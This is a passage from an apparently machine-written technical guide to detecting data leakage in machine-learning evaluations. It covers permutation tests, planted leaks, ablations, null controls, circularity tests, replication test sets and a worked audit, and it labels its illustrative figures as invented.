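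*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why 1 is added to both b and m. If there is no signal, the real answers are one more random arrangement, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. Many researchers use b/m instead, which can give an impossible p-value of zero. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, b/m gives a false positive 9.5% of the time (2/21).

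The shuffled runs must also repeat any search among models. Alve simulated a researcher who tried eight models on data from 40 people, with no real effect present, and kept the best. Shuffling the labels for only the winning model gave a false positive in 24% of simulated studies, compared with 4% when the whole search was repeated for every shuffle. These rates are imprecise because they come from about 25 simulated studies, but the cause of the difference is clear. Without the repeated search, the real score benefited from a choice among eight models and the shuffled scores did not, so the shuffled scores it had to beat were about 0.05 too low.

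Repeating everything has a consequence that is easy to overlook: the p-value no longer detects leaks. These figures are invented:

| Pipeline | Real answers | Average of 99 shuffles | Highest of 99 shuffles | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Effects measured on all 400 questions | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The leak raises the shuffled scores along with the real one, so both pipelines get the smallest p-value that 99 shuffles allow. That p-value is correct, because the ten components do score better than guessing in both pipelines. The inflation shows only in the average shuffled score of 0.29.

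A version that needs less computation fits the model once and shuffles only the labels that its predictions are compared with. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, a package for finding leakage, warns that this version cannot distinguish a real signal from a leak, since both make the predictions match the real labels. On simulated data with no signal and no leak, it also raised a false alarm 7.8% of the time instead of 5%.

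### Planting a leak

A null control at 0.25 can mean that the pipeline is clean or that the check is too weak. To find out, the engineer inserts a known leak, for example by giving the selector the effects measured on the held-out fold, and proceeds in this order:

1. Confirm that the leak raises the score.
2. Run the check and see whether it detects the leak.
3. Weaken the leak until the check misses it, which gives the smallest leak that the check can find.

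*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows why the first two steps are both necessary. Its audit looks for signs that a language model trained on a public benchmark by comparing the model's accuracy on the published questions with its accuracy on newly written versions of them. A model that memorised the published wording should do better on the originals. Opoku and Banahene tested the audit by deliberately training models on 100 benchmark questions.

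Opoku and Banahene's first attempt on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, failed at step 1. The training records ended with the letter of the right answer, but the scoring program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option, without showing it any letters. Training looked normal, but accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by four on untouched ones. The researchers had decided in advance to require a gain of at least five points, so they did not mistake this for evidence that leaks are harmless.

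They then leaked the text of the right option instead. Compared with untouched questions, accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked wording and by 51 points on the rewritten questions. The audit measures the difference between these gains, which was −2 points, so it missed the leak. The rewrites had kept the answer options word for word, and the model had memorised those. When the options were reworded too, the gain was 24 points, so comparing against those versions would have revealed about half of the 49-point gain.

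The same problem appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Leaking a question raised accuracy by an average of 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on paraphrases the model had never seen. The audit therefore missed about three-quarters of the effect, though the 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%.

The detection rate from step 3 can be low. With 200 questions, Opoku and Banahene's full decision rule detected a simulated ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. A simpler rule detected it in at least 96% of audits, but it cannot distinguish a leak from rewrites that happen to be harder. A negative result from the full rule is therefore very weak evidence against a ten-point leak.

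The engineer can do the same calculation for the null control. With 20 shuffles and an alarm at two standard errors, the check will find only about half of the leaks that add one point to the shuffled scores. With 80 shuffles it will find nearly all of them.

### Switching off one defence at a time

Planted leaks test the checks. To measure what each defence contributes, the engineer switches off one and leaves the others on, as Roth did, with the same questions, folds and random seed in both runs. Invented results might look like this:

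| Defence switched off | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.660 | |
| Recomputing effects in each fold | 0.710 | +5.0 |
| Choosing settings in the inner loop | 0.675 | +1.5 |
| Recomputing average activity in each fold | 0.660 | 0.0 |

This defence prevents the five points of inflation in the second row. The zero in the last row could mean that the leak is harmless in these data, or that the switch in the code does nothing. The engineer can tell which by checking whether the selector's inputs changed.

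Korkmaz made such a comparison on gene-activity data pooled from several studies. The leaky pipeline had an AUC of 0.791 and the guarded one 0.611, a difference of 0.180 with a 95% interval from 0.172 to 0.186. To test such a difference, Korkmaz's software compares the two pipelines over repeated cross-validation and randomly flips the signs of the differences. If the defence had no effect, positive and negative differences would be equally likely, and flipping the signs would often give an average difference as large as the observed one. The narrow interval covers only the variation between 20 ways of splitting the same patients, so a new group of patients could give a noticeably different result.

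The two runs need identical folds, or the difference between them will include the effect of changing the folds. Korkmaz's software gives no p-value when the folds differ. Switching off the grouping of related questions necessarily changes the folds, so in that case the engineer can instead average the results on each side over many random fold assignments.

This method measures only the leaks the engineer knows about, because an unknown leak raises both scores and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

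### What passes a null control and still fails

A null control covers only the empty cases that somebody thought to include. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines this problem for acceptance guards, meaning the tests by which an automated system decides whether to accept a scientific claim. It measures each guard by three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the guard accepts. It should be 0.
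- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that the guard accepts. It should be 1.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also pass an independent test of something the claim implies.

One guard accepts a simplified model of a physical system if the model can predict its own future. A model that reduces every state to zero does this perfectly, since its future is always zero. The guard accepted this empty model for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second guard, which checked whether the model preserved chosen measurements of the original system, rejected it for all 129. For the engineer, the empty model corresponds to the system with all 200 components off. If that system scored 0.60, a score of 0.66 for ten components would mean very little.

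The experiment on sparse autoencoders shows the opposite failure, in which the guard rejects every null but still accepts doubtful claims. Researchers often label each of an autoencoder's latents with the word most associated with its activity. The guard accepted a label if that word came next more than four times as often when the latent was active as in the text overall. The nulls were of four kinds: a random direction, a scrambled latent, a noisy copy of a latent and a latent that was almost never active. The guard rejected all 16 nulls, four for each of four combinations of model and layer.

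The consequence test then removed each accepted latent's contribution and measured whether the model became worse at predicting that word in particular. Of the 405 latents in the comparison, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity but different labels. The guard's acceptance was therefore informative, but more than half of the latents it accepted did not pass this test.

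Several details make the 45% uncertain:

- The removal test may miss real effects. Where a positive control worked, in the smaller of the two models, the test detected 90% of directions that should affect the word, and 40% of the accepted latents passed. In the larger model the positive control often had the wrong effect, so it could not confirm that the test worked.
- Activating a latent where it was normally silent supported 65% of the labels. Neither experiment supported the other 30% or so that failed both.
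- Another 191 latents had labels too rare to test. Counting them as failures lowers 45% to 31%.
- The nulls were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4, while the latents behind the noisy copies scored 137 or more.

The design also changed after the first results, although those pointed the same way, with 46% of latents passing compared with 7% of controls. The engineer's shuffled average of 0.25 has the same limit. It rules out certain leaks but does not show that the full system relies on the ten components. Showing that requires a second measurement, such as switching those ten off.

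### When a perfect fit is a warning

Shuffling also misses leaks built into the definition of the labels. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) studies data sets in which a fixed rule produces the labels and the rule's inputs are among the features. Held-out folds don't help, because their records also contain the rule's inputs. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to those inputs, so the pipeline scores at chance and appears free of leakage.

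Their circularity test uses a generalised additive model, which adds up one fitted curve per feature:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

with a further transformation for yes-or-no labels. They measure the fit by D², the share of the variation in the labels that the model explains, from 0 for always predicting the average to 1 for a perfect fit. The test has two steps:

1. Fit the model to every combination of features and find the simplest one with D² close to 1.
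2. Add all the other features and check whether their curves become flat at zero.

If both conditions hold, the labels are a function of the few features found in step 1.

Their main example is the search for earlier patents that bear on a new application. The data set has 425,065 pairs of a new patent and a candidate. A rule grades each candidate 3 if it belongs to the same patent family, 2 if an examiner cited it, 1 if the inventor cited it, and 0 otherwise. The features are three yes-or-no indicators for those same facts and two text-similarity scores.

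| Features in the model | D² |
|---|---|
| Two text scores | 62% |
| Examiner and family indicators, two text scores | 95% |
| Three citation indicators | 100% |
| All five features | 100%, with the text curves flat at zero |

The text scores are useful on their own but add nothing once the citations are available. Hagmann and Riezler then trained a neural network to tell relevant patents from irrelevant ones and measured F1, which combines the share of relevant patents found with the share of results that are relevant. The network scored 100% with the citations, but 0% when they set the citations to zero in the test data. A network trained without citations scored 75.9%, which is the realistic figure for an examiner who has not yet found the citations.

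The test's result is less clear when the features contain only part of the rule. With inventor citations alone, the network scored 83% and the text curves stayed strong. Adding examiner citations raised the score to nearly 100%, but one text curve still contributed a little. The test also becomes impractical with many features. Five features have 31 combinations, but 30 have over a billion, so a researcher has to start from a shortlist. A flexible model can fit a small data set closely by chance, so D² should then be calculated on held-out records.

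### Testing on new data

New data can expose leaks that no rerun will reproduce, but a lower score on new data has more than one possible cause. The best-known case is the rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split that drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on photographs like the old ones) + (true accuracy on the old kind − true accuracy on the new kind) + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score).

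The gap between a method's scores on the old and new test sets combines the effect of reusing the old set, the difference in difficulty between the sets, and chance. With 10,000 new photographs, chance accounts for about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues called reuse of the test set, the cause Roth suspects, an "unlikely explanation". They noted that the order of the models barely changed, and that each extra point on the old test set came with 1.1 extra points on the new one. Gains that came from reuse would have shrunk on the new set.

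Recht and colleagues also built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how often human annotators had agreed that a photograph matched its label. Compared with the old set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version matched to the original, 3.2 points lower on an easier version, and 2.1 points higher on the easiest. Difficulty alone could therefore produce a drop of this size. The researchers acknowledged that reuse could still have caused a similar drop in every model's accuracy, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

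Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why even the matched version was harder. The matching relied on noisy ratings from about ten annotators per photograph, so some of the new photographs had high ratings partly by luck, just as a few fair coins in a large pile will land heads ten times in a row and look two-headed. New ratings from 40 annotators averaged 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop, with a margin of 1.5. Reuse may explain some of that remainder, but not most of the drop.

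The engineer faces the same ambiguity. Suppose the ten components score 0.66 on the 400 questions and 0.58 on newly written ones. If the full system, which nobody tuned on either set, falls from 0.91 to 0.84, the new questions are about seven points harder, which accounts for nearly all of the selector's eight-point drop. Questions that the engineer drew from the same source and set aside at the start are an even better test, because they differ from the others only by chance.

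### Which check detects which leak

| Problem | Shuffled answers | Defence switched off | Circularity test | Locked-away questions | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features use held-out answers | Yes, if every run recomputes them | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Related questions in different folds | Yes, if they share a shuffled answer | Yes | No | Only if unrelated to the old questions | No |
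| Settings chosen by held-out score | Yes, if every run repeats the search | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| People's choices after seeing scores | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Labels computed from the features | No | Only by blanking those features | Yes | No | No |
| Flaw in the metric | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### The whole audit in order of cost

Suppose the engineer's first pipeline reports 0.71, and nobody yet knows that it loads an old table of effects measured on all 400 questions. The results below are invented.

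1. Inspect the data and the selector, with no new runs of the system. The engineer searches for copied questions and finds none. The circularity test, applied to the selector's 200 output scores, shows that measured effects alone give a D² of 83%. The other features still contribute, so the selector is not simply a plain ranking.
2. Run the cheap comparisons, which take a few thousand runs. The system with everything off scores 0.25, as it should. The chosen components score 0.74 on the training questions, only three points above the held-out score. That looks reassuring, but a leak would also shrink this gap.
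3. Shuffle the answers 20 times with the selector's settings fixed. This takes 100 fits, five per shuffle. The average is 0.29, so there is a leak. The engineer computes one feature at a time from scratch, and the average falls to 0.25 when the effects no longer come from the old table.
4. Rerun the repaired pipeline with nested cross-validation, which takes 505 fits. The score is 0.66, so the leak had added five points. The plain ranking, with effects from the training folds, scores 0.65. On a second measurement, agreement with the full system's answers, the two are level.
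5. Plant a different leak. The null control has already detected a leak through features, but not one through copied questions. The engineer copies 40 questions from each held-out fold into the training folds, keeps their shuffled answers, and repeats the 100 fits. The average rises to 0.27, so the check can detect copies too.
6. Shuffle the answers 20 more times, now repeating the search over settings. This takes 10,100 fits. The average is 0.25, so the tuning does not leak.
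7. Score the final selector on 100 locked-away questions. This takes only 100 runs, but it comes last because the engineer can do it only once. The score is 0.63, with a standard error of 4.8 points. That is consistent with 0.66, but it would also be consistent with several points of inflation from earlier rounds of development.
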